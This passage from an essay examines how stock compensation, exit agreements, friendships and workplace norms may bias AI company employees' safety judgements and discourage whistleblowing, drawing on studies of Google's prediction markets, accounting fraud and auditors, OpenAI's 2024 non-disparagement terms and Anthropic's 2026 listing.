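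Koch's markets had no general optimistic bias, even at the start. The 57 traders were hand-picked, and each made about 220 trades for no prize except recognition. But nearly all the questions were about outside events, such as commodity prices, unemployment and elections. Google's employees weren't optimistic about outside news either, so Koch's staff may have been accurate because they weren't judging their own work.

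Employees can also know things that their managers don't. In 2020 the engineer Dan Schwarz launched a second prediction market at Google, which later ran a contest on the progress of language models. In *The Death and Life of Prediction Markets at Google*, Schwarz recalls that when OpenAI released ChatGPT six months into the contest, most of the employees working closely on such models were much less surprised than management. This is one participant's recollection, but it suggests that dismissing everything insiders say would mean losing real knowledge.

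### How Google's optimism faded

According to estimates in the 2013 draft, traders overpriced good outcomes by about 21 points when the markets opened in 2005, but this bias had disappeared by September 2007. Employees who had made money in the past tended to bet against optimistic prices, and they continued to make money.

Trading experience alone made no clear difference to an employee's optimism. Much of the market's improvement came from which employees kept trading. Only about 36% of the people who traded in one quarter traded again in the next, and those who had done well were more likely to return. Individual employees may also have learned, but this selection alone could have made the market more accurate.

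Most workplaces have no prediction market to penalize overconfidence. An engineer who is always too confident about deadlines would lose Goobles in Google's market, but in an ordinary meeting may seem committed and get the next project.

### Share prices and mood

When Google's share price rose by 2%, roughly a typical daily movement, traders in the prediction markets priced outcomes that were good for the company 3 to 4 points higher. The effect disappeared within about two days. News that improved Google's prospects should have raised confidence for longer, so Cowgill and Zitzewitz attribute the effect to a change of mood.

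In *Stock Compensation and Employee Attention*, Cowgill and Zitzewitz looked for that mood elsewhere at Google. They combined its share price with records of work, job interviews and ratings of new ideas between 2004 and 2008, and with a staff survey from September 2006. Daily share price movements are almost impossible to predict, so comparing days when the price rose with days when it fell is close to an experiment.

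Employees were slightly happier with their jobs on days when their company's shares rose. A rise of one standard deviation, about 2.3%, made an employee with average share grants 0.01 standard deviations more satisfied. In a ranking of 1,000 employees by satisfaction, that would move someone in the middle up about four places. Employees also went home about two and a half minutes earlier. These effects lasted one or two working days.

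When employees were in a better mood, they gave job candidates slightly lower scores and rated colleagues' ideas more harshly. An engineering candidate interviewed on a day when the shares did well was about 0.8 percentage points less likely to pass the round, compared with a pass rate of roughly 35% across all interview rounds. So a rising share price doesn't necessarily make a safety evaluator easier to satisfy. The evaluator might feel more confident about the company and still be stricter about the model they are evaluating.

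The mood of employees with larger stock grants depended more on Google's share price. But Google did not assign grants at random, so people who received more may have differed in other ways. The pattern remained after Cowgill and Zitzewitz allowed for start date, region and seniority. Employees with large grants were no more sensitive than others to the stock market as a whole, and a personality test did not show them to be less emotionally stable. The most committed employees may still have both received more shares and cared more about the company's fortunes.

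The study measures how employees react to changes in the price of their shares, not the effect of owning them. If owning shares raised employees' confidence by a constant amount, comparing one day with another would not reveal it. The evidence that beliefs changed also comes from comparing days, so it doesn't establish that employees with more shares changed their beliefs more. Google's grants were also much smaller than the holdings at Anthropic.

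### Employees as investors

Many employees choose to put their retirement savings into their employer's shares, although they would then lose both their job and their savings if the company failed. In *Excessive Extrapolation and the Allocation of 401(k) Accounts to Company Stock*, Benartzi (2001) studied retirement plans at large American companies. Employees put about 40% of the contributions they controlled into their employer's shares where those shares had done best over the previous ten years, compared with about 10% where they had done worst.

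The shares that employees favoured did not go on to do better, as they should have if employees had been acting on inside knowledge. Employees seem to have assumed that past success would continue, as many outside investors do. They could have known useful things about their companies and still chosen no better, because a share price already reflects what the public knows and is very hard to beat. Still, an employee's willingness to hold the company's shares, for instance by declining to sell in a tender offer like Anthropic's, is weak evidence that the company is sound.

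Employees' optimism can also be a reason for companies to pay them in stock options. A junior employee can hardly affect the share price, so options should give them little extra motivation. Someone with most of their wealth in one company should also value its options at less than they cost to provide. Bergman and Jenter (2007), in *Employee Sentiment and Stock Option Compensation*, suggest that companies grant options anyway because optimistic employees overvalue them and accept less pay in other forms. They found that companies used options more for ordinary staff when those staff were likely to be too optimistic about the shares.

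Google's head of human resources wrote that the company had used shares to screen job candidates, reasoning that only "risk-seeking, entrepreneurial types" would give up $20,000 or more in salary for shares. If AI companies attract people in the same way, this selection effect could explain some of their employees' confidence.

### Questions without answers

Google's organisers wrote every question so that it could be settled by the end of the quarter, but many claims about AI safety never get such a clear answer. If an evaluator says a model could not help a novice make a biological weapon, and no attack follows, the evaluator may have been right, or nobody may have tried.

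The risk of a rare accident is especially hard to learn from experience. Suppose that employees think each release of a new model has a 1% chance of causing a serious accident, when the true figure is 5%. The chance of ten releases without an accident is 90% if the employees are right and 60% if the risk is 5%. After ten safe releases, someone who began by thinking the two figures equally likely would put the chance that the employees were right at 60%. Those releases may take several years, yet they would provide only weak evidence, and it would favour the wrong figure. By contrast, the Google traders who priced good outcomes at 46% when they came true 20% of the time could have noticed their error within a few dozen questions.

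Some questions about safety can be answered quickly. Within weeks of a release, a company can find out whether outsiders have got round its safeguards, or whether a more thorough test has overturned an earlier result. If evaluators wrote down their predictions on such questions, others could check their accuracy over time. Accurate predictions wouldn't guarantee good judgement about rarer and larger dangers, but repeated overconfidence would be a reason to doubt that judgement.

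Managers may not want to know what their employees predict. Cowgill and Zitzewitz knew of four companies where senior management had shut down or restricted a prediction market after it forecast trouble with a project. One of those projects became a well-known failure. Before launching the second market at Google, Schwarz had built a prototype at Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving car company, that collected engineers' forecasts of Waymo's safety measurements. The engineers disagreed about which projects would do most to reduce collisions. One vice-president told Schwarz that the prototype would help spread the safety measurements between divisions, and that his own division's goal was to restrict them. No manager at Waymo backed the prototype, and Schwarz left within a year.

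## Do shares discourage employees from speaking out?

Employees who own shares in their company will probably make those shares less valuable if they expose false accounts or reveal that a model is more dangerous than the company has admitted. To find out whether this keeps employees quiet, economists have mainly studied accounting scandals, because lawsuits and company filings record who was accused, how staff were paid and whether anyone inside the company spoke out publicly.

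### Options at companies accused of misreporting

In *Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting*, Call, Kedia and Rajgopal (2016) studied 663 American companies whose shareholders sued them for misreporting their finances between 1996 and 2011. They reasoned that misreporting usually inflates profits and so raises the share price, which makes employees' options worth more while it goes undetected. Options can also lose value faster than shares. If bad news cuts the share price from $30 to $20, a shareholder loses a third of their money, but an option to buy at $20 becomes almost worthless.

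According to AthensCEO's *New Research from Columbia Business School Explains Why There Are So Few Whistle-blowers* (2016), the comparison group was every company in ExecuComp, a database of executive pay, that had not been accused. The simple averages below therefore don't compare companies matched by size or industry. Posner (2016), a lawyer who summarised the study, gives these figures for options granted to ordinary staff.

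| Companies | Options granted, as a share of all the company's shares |
|---|---|
| Not accused | 1.62% |
| Accused, before the alleged misreporting | 2.17% |
| Accused, from its start until discovery | 2.49% |
| Accused, after discovery | 1.67% |
| Accused, during the misreporting, no whistleblower | 2.44% |
| Accused, during the misreporting, with a whistleblower | 1.37% |

The last two rows can both be below the 2.49% figure because they cover a slightly different period. These rows are the main evidence that options keep people quiet. Companies where no employee blew the whistle had granted 78% more options than companies where someone did. The gap was similar for options that employees had already built up, which covered 6.14% of the company's shares where nobody blew the whistle and 3.47% where somebody did.

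The evidence that companies grant options to keep employees quiet is weaker. Accused companies were already granting more options than others before the alleged misreporting began, and that earlier difference accounts for about three-fifths of the gap during it. Only the rise in their grants from 2.17% to 2.49% coincides with the alleged misreporting. The fall in grants after discovery has an obvious alternative explanation, since employees have little use for options in a company whose share price has just collapsed.

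The whistleblowing result also rests on few cases. *Researchers Find Companies Issue More Stock Options When They're Committing Fraud* (Morris, 2017) notes that employees exposed only about 10% of the 663 companies, or roughly 66. The study counted reports to regulators or the media, so it would not include an accountant who complained only to a manager and got nowhere.

### Other explanations

Sloan (2016), in *Discussion of: Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting*, called the evidence "largely circumstantial and puzzling in several respects" and wanted further research to rule out other explanations. Call and colleagues also called it "circumstantial", because they could not observe why any employee spoke or kept quiet. Rajgopal made a stronger claim in the Columbia announcement that AthensCEO carried, saying that even a small increase in share-based pay can make an employee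 less likely to report wrongdoing.

The pattern could arise in several ways even if options silence no one. A company that is hiding poor results may be short of cash, and options cost no cash to grant. Its staff may also believe the inflated results and willingly accept options in place of salary, as Bergman and Jenter would predict. Industry could also matter, because American law has long rewarded people who report fraud against the government. Whistleblowers may therefore be more common at hospitals and defence contractors, which may also grant fewer options than software companies.

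*Rank and File Equity Compensation and Earnings Management* (Holderness, Huffman and Lewis-Western, 2019) tested two of these explanations on a related question. It found that when companies gave ordinary staff more options, they also did more to flatter their reported profits, more through business decisions, such as postponing spending, than through bookkeeping. Neither a shortage of cash nor an overvalued share price accounted for the link. But the study was about who helps to flatter profits, not who reports the practice, so both explanations could still apply to whistleblowing.

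In the same research, the link was weaker at companies under closer monitoring. A summary of the work, CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How Rank and File Equity Compensation Affects Earnings Management* (2019), suggests that monitors pay more attention to financial reports when companies give ordinary staff a lot of equity. If so, auditors and analysts may find misreporting at these companies before any employee has to decide whether to expose it. There would then be fewer whistleblowers even if options had no effect on employees' willingness to speak out.

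The study could also understate the effect, because its accused group includes only companies that were caught. If options keep a fraud hidden, the company that committed it is missing from that group and may even be in the comparison group.

The sums per person were fairly small. At a company worth $1 billion with 2,000 employees, options over 6.14% of the shares would cover about $31,000 of stock per employee, and options over 3.47% about $17,000. Most people would want more than the difference to overlook a fraud, particularly as they'd have to pay the exercise price first. At Anthropic's listing, employees' options covered about 14% of its existing shares, and the average employee's equity was worth $44 million. Even if options had little effect at ordinary companies in the 1990s and 2000s, they could have a large effect at Anthropic.

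### What people say they would do

Experimenters can assign people different kinds of share pay and ask whether they would report a fraud, so differences between companies don't affect the results. In *The Effects of Compensation Structures and Monetary Rewards on Managers' Decisions*, Rose, Brink and Norman (2018) compared restricted stock, which managers can't yet sell, with unrestricted stock. Restricted stock made managers more likely to blow the whistle when the reward for doing so was large, but could discourage them when it was not. Managers with unrestricted stock can sell before the bad news comes out, while those with restricted stock lose money when the price falls and so need another reason to report.

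Most of the cases that Call and colleagues studied came before August 2011, when the current American reward programme took effect. The programme pays people who report securities violations 10% to 30% of the penalties collected. An AI employee with a safety concern may also have no reward to claim, because a company can make a reckless decision about a model without breaking any securities law.

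*How stock options influence whistleblowing intentions*, a draft paper by Scheetz, Wall and Wilson, reports an experiment with 211 people who had received options at work, most of them managers or executives. Participants read about a department manager who gets about 80% of their yearly pay in options and discovers that a superior is falsifying the accounts. They rated from 1 to 7 how likely they would be to report the superior through an anonymous hotline. Versions of the scenario differed in when the options vested and whether they were worth anything at the current share price of $30.

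| | Option to buy at $20 | Option to buy at $40 |
|---|---|---|
| A quarter of the options vest tomorrow | 6.04 | about 5.4 |
| None vest for four years | about 5.4 | 5.80 |

(The two approximate figures are worked out from the published averages, assuming groups of equal size.)

People with valuable options about to vest were the most willing to report, although they should have been the least willing if options simply discouraged reporting. Scheetz and colleagues suggest that people with something immediate to lose want to stop the fraud before it does more damage. A more self-interested explanation is that they planned to sell before reporting. Among participants whose options were about to vest, 65% said they would sell after discovering the problem, and 85% of those asked knew that this would be insider trading. However, people who intended to sell were no more or less likely to report.

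Scheetz and colleagues also surveyed a comparison group of 216 salaried workers without options. This group averaged 5.85 and the option holders 5.69, a difference that could easily have been chance. The researchers take this as support for Sloan, but the support is weak because 57% of the comparison group had held options at some point. Nearly everyone also claimed to be willing to report, as people tend to when reporting carries no risk.

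In a later experiment, *Restricted Stock is on the Rise* (2022), longer vesting went with more whistleblowing among people at public companies and less among people at private ones. One experiment on hypothetical fraud can't establish that long vesting schedules discouraged Anthropic's employees from speaking until 19 November 2026 and encouraged them afterwards, though the result would imply this if taken literally. The experiments still give good reason to doubt that more equity always means less reporting. The effect seems to depend on whether and when employees can sell, and on what else they would gain or lose by speaking.

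### OpenAI's exit agreements

OpenAI's terms were much less open to interpretation. A non-disparagement agreement is a contract in which a person promises not to criticise a company. It goes further than a confidentiality agreement, which protects information such as trade secrets, because it also covers opinions based only on public facts. American employers often offer departing staff severance pay in return for signing one, whereas OpenAI used equity that staff had already earned to get them to sign.

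In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper described OpenAI's exit agreements in Vox. OpenAI's staff then held "profit participation units", rights to a share of the company's profits. Under documents that applied to them from the start, they would lose even vested units unless they signed a "general release" within 60 days of leaving. A general release is normally a promise not to sue, but the one OpenAI sent to departing staff also barred them from ever criticising the company and from revealing that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and later broke the agreement, could lose all their vested equity, according to the passages of Piper's report that Futurism reproduced.

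Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who had joined OpenAI in 2022, resigned in 2024 and refused to sign the exit agreement. His refusal put at risk equity that TIME valued at about $2 million. On the LessWrong forum, Kokotajlo estimated that it was at least 85% of his family's net worth. If both figures are right, losing it would have left the family with at most about $350,000. He wrote that he wanted to remain able to criticise the company, though he wasn't yet sure what he would say. The confidentiality agreement he had signed on joining still applied, so refusing the exit agreement left him free to give opinions but not to disclose secrets.

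Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, responded on X on 18 May, saying that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity (Getahun, *Sam Altman addresses 'potential equity cancellation' in OpenAI exit agreements*). He also said that he had not known about the provision but should have, and that the company had already been rewriting its exit paperwork for about a month.

Four days later Vox published some of the documents, which senior executives had signed. Altman had signed the incorporation papers that gave the company power to cancel vested equity. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, had signed exit agreements, and Diane Yoon, then head of human resources, had signed letters telling people they must agree to the terms. In two cases the company had given departing employees seven days to sign, although the original terms allowed 60.

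Gizmodo thought the documents suggested that Altman had known after all. A signature on incorporation papers doesn't prove that, because chief executives sign long documents they haven't read closely. It is harder to explain why OpenAI was still issuing the same kind of wording on 29 April when, by its own account, its executives had noticed the problem in February.

On 23 May OpenAI wrote to former employees that it had not cancelled, and would not cancel, any vested units, whether or not they had signed. According to NBC Los Angeles (2024), it also said it would remove non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers and release former staff from existing ones "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual". Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) described this as a release for "a majority" of past employees. The exception may matter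 more than its size suggests, because senior people are the most likely to have negotiated mutual agreements and often know the most. The promise not to cancel vested units also appears to have covered Kokotajlo, who would therefore have kept the equity he had expected to lose.

The threat may have had an effect even though OpenAI never cancelled anyone's equity. The company had no reason to carry it out against people who signed and stayed quiet. A court might well have refused to enforce the clause, since contract law generally requires a company to give something new in return for a new promise. But a departing employee would have had to risk most of their savings on winning that case, and some had a week to find a lawyer.

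The secrecy could also have misled outsiders, who might have noticed how few former employees criticised OpenAI and concluded that most had little to complain about. If they had known about the agreements, they would have learned almost nothing from the silence. Another participant in the LessWrong discussion argued that people who sign secret non-disparagement agreements should not hold positions where others might take their silence about a company as approval.

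### Terms since 2024

Exit agreements are private contracts, so outsiders usually learn their terms only when someone leaks them or the company discloses them. In July 2024, after people on LessWrong asked whether Anthropic used similar terms, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that the company had routinely put non-disparagement clauses in severance agreements but had never tied them to vested equity. He said it was removing the clauses and would not enforce old ones against anyone who raised safety concerns. The same month, anonymous OpenAI employees complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American financial regulator, that other parts of their agreements discouraged them from going to the authorities.

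By 2026 at least one former OpenAI researcher had publicly criticised the company's valuation while most of his own wealth depended on it. Andrew Ho left in July after eight months and the next morning advised his former colleagues on X to sell their shares whenever they could. He thought the leading AI companies were overvalued and that OpenAI's share price could plausibly fall by half after a listing. Ho told Roytburg (2026), in *‘I’m just stuck’*, that he held about $700,000 of vested equity, which he couldn't sell until OpenAI had listed and the lock-up had ended.

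If Ho was right about the shares falling by half, he stood to lose $350,000, and his posts could only make that more likely. So a large holding does not stop everyone from speaking out. But he criticised OpenAI as an investment and said nothing about its safety. He was also starting a business that would sell training data to AI companies, so he had reason to stay on good terms with them. Ho suspected that most of his former colleagues didn't think much about whether their shares were overvalued. If that is true, they are poor examples of people who calculate how much speaking out could cost them.

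### Discouragement without a clause

A non-disparagement clause forbids criticism of the company, even by someone who owns no shares. Because it is written down, a journalist can publish it, a judge can strike it out and the company can withdraw it. Shares can discourage criticism without forbidding it, because an employee who owns them can lose money by speaking out, in ways that no document mentions.

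Suppose an employee of a private AI company has $3 million of vested equity and $3 million unvested, and is considering publicly criticising the company's safety work. The table compares what this might cost them, using invented but plausible odds.

| What happens | Assumption | Cost to the employee |
|---|---|---|
| The company cancels vested equity under an exit agreement | It carries out the threat | $3 million |
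| The criticism lowers the share price | A fall of 1% | $60,000 |
| The company dismisses the employee | A 20% chance | $600,000 on average |
| The company leaves the employee out of the next tender offer | The shares halve in value before another chance to sell | $1.5 million |

A fall in the share price is the smallest of these costs, and the only one that comes simply from owning shares. Most criticism by a single employee would not move the price. The larger costs arise because the company controls whether the employee can keep or sell the equity. An employee with $3 million in freely tradable shares of the same company would risk only a fall in their price.

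A tender offer can give a company this control. OpenAI's documents, for example, let it decide which former employees could sell their units in one. Piper reported that when one departing employee objected to the threat to cancel equity, the company pointed to future sales instead. OpenAI later said that former employees had always been able to sell at the same price regardless of where they worked, and that it did not expect this to change. This reassured people who had joined a competitor, but OpenAI did not mention people who had criticised it. Its promise never to cancel vested units would also be of little use to someone it never allowed to sell them.

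Shares can discourage employees from speaking out even if the company threatens no one. Employees who depend on an invitation to the next share sale can't know which remarks would lose them their place, and asking would draw attention to them. Cautious employees will avoid criticism that management might have tolerated, whereas a clear rule would at least have told them where the limit was. Managers may not intend to punish anyone, and may sincerely believe that their staff feel free to speak.

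A stock market listing removes much of this control. Once the lock-up ends, a former employee can sell vested shares through any broker, and the company can't stop a particular critic from selling.

Employees with unvested equity are in the same position after a listing as before it. American companies can dismiss most workers for almost any reason, and dismissed workers normally lose their unvested equity. Managers also decide who receives new grants, so even after six years at the company, an employee may still have a large sum that depends on managers' goodwill. Some people give the money up, as Jacob Coxon did by leaving Anthropic two months before any of his equity vested, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Others may wait until the next vesting date to speak out. Waiting three months does little harm when the complaint is about a company's general direction, but it may delay a warning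 about a particular model until after the model's release.

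## How do friendships, shared beliefs and office norms affect judgement?

An evaluator who owns no shares may still hesitate to call a safety test inadequate if a close friend spent six months building it. Employees also get many of their beliefs about the company from colleagues, and learn from their reactions which criticisms are welcome. These pressures are harder to measure than shareholdings, and most of the research on them comes from auditing and ordinary office work.

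### Friends, and other people's opinions

Friendship can affect what people believe about a colleague's work and what they are willing to say about it. The evidence on belief is mixed. Google's employees bet optimistically on their friends' projects, but in the company-valuation experiment, a short chat with a client added no clear bias.

Voicing a safety concern about a friend's work is harder than having one, because the criticism can sound like an accusation. An engineer can mention a bug in a friend's billing software over lunch, but telling a friend that they have understated a danger to the public calls into question their competence, and perhaps their honesty. Many people would raise that concern in private and never repeat it to a manager or a journalist.

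Employees also have to rely on colleagues for most of what they know. In a company of more than 5,000 people, a biologist who tests whether a model could help make a weapon has to take someone else's word on whether it deceives its users. This is sensible, since the colleague knows more, but it misleads when people count the same evidence several times. Suppose a model is as likely to be safe as unsafe, and each evaluator judges correctly 70% of the time. If five evaluators test it separately and all call it safe, the chance that they are right is nearly 99%. If one tests it and calls it safe, and the other four take that person's word, the chance is still only 70%, though a manager would hear five people call it safe in both cases. The Google traders bet like their neighbours, which suggests people often pick up opinions this way.

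### Loyalty to the group

People identify with a group when they treat its successes and failures as their own. Auditors are useful for studying this because they must work closely with clients while staying independent of them. For *Auditors' Identification with Their Clients and Its Effect on Auditors' Objectivity*, Bamber and Iyer (2007) surveyed 252 practising auditors and measured how strongly each identified with a client. Those who identified more strongly were more likely to give way to the client's preferred position. More experienced auditors and those who identified strongly with their profession were less likely to give way.

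Svanberg and Öhman (2015) found the same pattern among 141 auditors at smaller firms in Sweden. Auditors who identified with a client were also more likely to act in ways that lowered audit quality, so the bias was not limited to close calls at the end of the audit. Both studies were surveys, which can't establish the direction of causation. Auditors may identify with clients whose accounts they have already found reliable, and giving way to such a client may sometimes be right.

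*The Effects of Client Identity Strength and Professional Identity Salience* (Bauer, 2015) reports two experiments in which the auditors had no history with the client. Auditors who shared the client's values still agreed more with its preferred accounting, unless they had been reminded of their professional identity. Attachment can therefore form quickly, and moving people to a new client every few years may not prevent it. It also does not depend on money. Salterio, who studied German and American auditors, told the Smith School of Business that researchers could produce the effect in a laboratory with "no money on the table".

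An AI company's safety evaluators are in a more difficult position than auditors, because they judge their own employer's work. Many joined the company because they shared its values, and in Bauer's experiments shared values were enough to bias auditors. Safety evaluators also lack the long-established professional bodies and written standards that auditors have. Instead, they have an informal community of safety researchers across companies, universities and non-profits, and many of them value its members' good opinion.

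### Unspoken rules about criticism

Employees in many organisations keep quiet about problems that managers would want to know about. Morrison and Milliken called this "organizational silence" in a 2000 theoretical paper. They described how employees interpret their workplace together and can come to believe that speaking up is unwise. One person's bad experience can then discourage many colleagues who have never tried to speak up.

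Detert and Edmondson (2011), in *Implicit Voice Theories*, looked for the specific beliefs that keep employees silent. In interviews at a large corporation, they found that employees held back even suggestions meant to help the company, because of rules they took for granted about when speaking up was risky or inappropriate. A survey then tested whether people elsewhere held the same beliefs. Two further studies developed questionnaires to measure belief in five of the rules, and found that these beliefs helped explain silence beyond what other factors could. A reader's summary, *Implicit voice theories* (2012), lists the five. The examples in the table are invented.

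| Unspoken rule | How it could silence a safety evaluator |
|---|---|
| People identify with their work and will take criticism personally | The head of the team designed the test that now looks too easy |
| Don't speak without solid data or a solution | A model behaves strangely in three runs out of 200, and nobody knows why |
| Don't go over the boss's head | The boss has accepted a result that the evaluator thinks the chief executive should question |
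| Don't embarrass the boss in front of others | The doubt occurs to the evaluator while the boss is presenting the report |
| Speaking up damages careers | The next round of promotions is a month away |

The rule about solid data may do the most harm to safety work, because early signs of danger are usually ambiguous, as they were for the engineers who doubted the space shuttle *Challenger* before its last launch. The rule about taking criticism personally may be especially strong at a company that prides itself on caution, because an employee who calls the company's precautions careless is criticising what colleagues are proudest of.

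Employees may have learned all five rules in earlier jobs, so they can follow them even at a company that has never punished anyone for speaking up. Outsiders therefore shouldn't assume that a quiet workforce has been threatened.

Criticism takes courage because critics risk seeming disloyal. Detert and a colleague reported in *The Courage to Be Candid* (MIT Sloan Management Review) that the more courageous people think an act at work is, the less often anyone does it. Fear would explain this, but people may also call an act courageous because they seldom see it. Either way, a company is least likely to hear the criticisms that seem to take the most courage.

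### A small world

Staff at AI companies, their critics and the people who fund those critics often know one another well. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that most of Anthropic's early employees came from the AI safety community. Many also came from effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that tries to use evidence and reason to do the most good. The movement came to treat AI as one of the most neglected dangers. Some of its largest donors invested early in Anthropic, and some of the company's fiercest critics also belong to it.

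Holden Karnofsky has had many of these ties. He co-founded Open Philanthropy, one of the largest funders associated with effective altruism, and sat on OpenAI's board from 2017 to 2021. He is married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president. The couple lived with her brother Dario, now Anthropic's chief executive, while they were engaged, according to *Anthropic hired president Daniela Amodei’s husband* (Mathews and Goldman, 2025). In January 2025 Karnofsky joined Anthropic to work on its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing the risks of powerful models. He reported to Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer. Anthropic did not announce the appointment, but confirmed it when asked.

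Karnofsky disclosed his conflict of interest in *Joining the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace*. He explained that he was leaving Open Philanthropy for a think tank partly to end confusion about his role in its grants, given his marriage to the president of Anthropic. One reader guessed that he might be among the ten people who would lose most from a pause in AI development, and asked whether he would reduce his stake. Karnofsky replied that the shares were his wife's, that they carried important voting rights, and that she had no immediate plan to sell or donate all of them. He thought selling would make little difference because he "could still not claim impartiality" while married to Anthropic's president, and that readers would have to decide for themselves how much to discount his arguments.

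Karnofsky was probably right that his marriage mattered more than the shares. Anyone would find it hard to conclude that their spouse's life's work was endangering the public. But he also said that the world would pause AI development if it were up to him, and that nearly everything he advocated would reduce the value of the equity, if it had any effect. His ties had not led him to the most convenient view on pausing. They could still affect smaller judgements, such as whether a particular precaution is good enough. His later job involved judgements of this kind, and outsiders can seldom check them.

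Financial incentives can also affect people who don't work for an AI company. Anthropic's co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, and the pledged shares were worth about $130 billion at the close of the first day's trading. Much of that could go to causes that effective altruists support, including AI safety. A researcher at a small non-profit may therefore hesitate to criticise a company whose founders could become its funders, even if none of the founders would hold a grudge.

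These ties did not prevent a public quarrel in 2026. On the day Anthropic went public, more than 100 people protested outside its headquarters in San Francisco, demanding a ban on using AI systems to build more powerful AI without human direction. Jacob Coxon, the researcher who had given up his equity to leave the company, spoke to them. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Nolan that Anthropic did not speak for the AI safety community, and that many researchers he knew thought it "the most likely company to get everyone killed". Former employees also described a struggle to preserve the company's cautious culture as it grew.

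Anthropic's spokesperson replied that the company had tried to create "a race to the top on safety", in which a careful developer's commercial success would push rivals to compete on safety, and that it remained true to that vision. NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) reported that, at the listing, Dario Amodei said an "obsession with safety" had been part of Anthropic from the start. Opinion outside the company was mixed. In the commentary *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026), a writer who follows the industry closely, called Anthropic's safety culture "relatively strong" but still inadequate.

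Adler's remark is evidence about the people he knows, who may be no more representative than an employee's friends at work. He also co-founded an organisation that sets safety benchmarks for AI companies, so he has a professional interest in whether the companies' own standards seem sufficient. Critics whose friends think Anthropic is dangerous may find it awkward to tell them that one of its risk reports was good.

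### Who joins and who leaves

A company can take risks that few of its employees would choose. Kovarik's *Irresponsible Companies Can Be Made of Responsible Employees* gives the example of a company choosing between an option with a 10% chance of destroying the world but no other cost, and one that is certain to lose it 20% of its market share. The company can't lose more than everything, so financially the end of the world is no worse for it than bankruptcy. The first option therefore has an expected cost of about 10% of the business, and the second about 20%. A company that cared only about money would choose the first, though almost any employee would prefer the second.

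Kovarik suggests several ways such a company could still get its staff to cooperate, without anyone planning it. One is selective hiring. Suppose that the true risk is 10%, and that a third of qualified candidates estimate it at 2%, a third at 10% and a third at 18%. If all of the first group, half of the second and none of the third are willing to join, the average estimate inside the company will be under 5%, even though every employee is sincere and none has changed their mind.

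A company can also make resistance seem futile by replacing any employee who refuses to do a dangerous task, so that the employee loses their job and the task still gets done. A group that refused together might stop the project, but its members would have to trust one another to refuse. Kovarik notes that refusing alone still has some effect, because it causes delay and the replacement is probably less skilled. A third method is to divide information between teams so that nobody sees enough to recognise the danger.

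Kovarik offered these as possibilities, not as a description of real companies. An OpenAI employee who replied to the post thought that some of them applied there:

- **Hiring and leaving.** Selective hiring was "very real", because many people worried about existential risk (human extinction or a comparable disaster) refused to join. Those who cared most often became very stressed and left.
- **Dismissals.** Apart from one complicated case, the employee did not think that OpenAI fired people for worrying about existential risk. Most of those who left had felt sidelined or unhappy.
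- **Divided information.** This probably explained little. Teams in any large company fail to talk to one another, and telling people more would not have worried many of them.
- **Rewards.** Staff won promotion and resources for work that was obviously useful to the company. Safety research got more support if it also improved the product or prevented an embarrassing failure.

The employee also guessed that the great majority of colleagues did not take existential risk seriously, and that most saw their work as just a job. This is one person's impression, but if it is right, some employees may be silent because they have never thought much about the danger, which is a simpler explanation than fear or wishful thinking. Their calm would then not be evidence that they had examined the company's precautions and approved of them.

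When a company grows fast, most of its workforce may not share the founders' convictions, even if every early employee stays and keeps them. The same employee said OpenAI had roughly doubled in size every year. At that rate, at least half the staff have been there for less than a year and at least seven-eighths for less than three years.

Anthropic tries to control this through a culture interview that every candidate must take. One applicant told Axios they were asked how they would feel if the company abandoned its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its stock went to zero as a result. Interviewers work from suggested questions rather than a fixed script, and other applicants remembered a more general question about safety and revenue. Two former employees said the company had not always asked the question, though posts on Blind, an anonymous forum for employees, suggest it was in use by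 2025. A source familiar with the matter said Dario Amodei had doubted whether newer employees were joining for the right reasons.

Even if the question is meant to find people who care less about money, candidates can guess the answer the company wants, and some pay thousands of dollars for interview coaching. One wrote on Blind that they had admitted they would not be happy to see the stock go to zero, and that the interviewer hadn't seemed to like it. If the company marks such answers down, it may reject some candid people and hire some who hide their views. The question also tests whether candidates would support management's decision to stop, but a safety evaluator may need to tell managers to stop when they want to go on. Someone devoted to the company's mission could find that harder than someone who sees the company as an ordinary employer.

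### The belief that a rival would be worse

Many employees who worry about AI justify working on it by saying that someone else would build it anyway. The OpenAI employee heard colleagues argue this about their own jobs and about the company. A stronger version is that if a careful company stopped, a less careful one would take its place. Another participant in the discussion of Kovarik's post thought that this belief explained at least as much as any pressure on staff did, and that it might well be sound. But the participant found it worrying that people at so many different companies held it.

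They can't all be right. Suppose three companies are equally likely to lead the field, and the chance of a disaster depends on which one does. If one shuts down, the other two each have an even chance of leading.

| Company | Chance of disaster if it leads | Overall chance if it shuts down |
|---|---|---|
| Careful | 10% | 25% |
| Average | 20% | 20% |
| Careless | 30% | 15% |

With all three competing, the overall chance is 20%. Employees of the careful company are right that closing it would make the world more dangerous. Employees of the average company are wrong to believe the same of theirs, since closing it would make no difference, and so are employees of the careless company, since closing theirs would make the world safer. Yet people at all three could sincerely believe that theirs was the careful one, because there is no agreed measure of carefulness and employees know their own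 colleagues' good intentions much better than those of strangers at a rival.

Even the most careful company could be wrong to stay, because its presence may change how the others behave, and the table leaves that effect out. Competition may make every company hurry. Coxon told Axios, "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners." The world would be safer without the careful company if its departure let the other two slow down enough to cut their risks by more than five percentage points each.

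A careful company may also improve its rivals, which is Anthropic's argument for a race to the top. Fore (2026), in *Anthropic CEO asks new hires to tell rival companies why*, reported that Dario Amodei asks new employees to explain their decision to the companies they turned down. Amodei reasons that a company that hears this five times "gets really sick of it", and presumably changes. That could work if rivals badly want to hire those people. But every cautious researcher who chooses Anthropic is also one fewer at a rival, where caution may be scarcer.

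The belief about rivals can therefore be a good reason to work at one company and a poor reason to work at another. It does little to justify any particular risk, because a company can run a two-week test and still compete. Employees who rely on the belief could say in advance what would change their minds, such as a rival adopting stricter rules than their own company. If nothing would change their minds, they will be able to use the belief to excuse whatever their company does.

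### When social ties help

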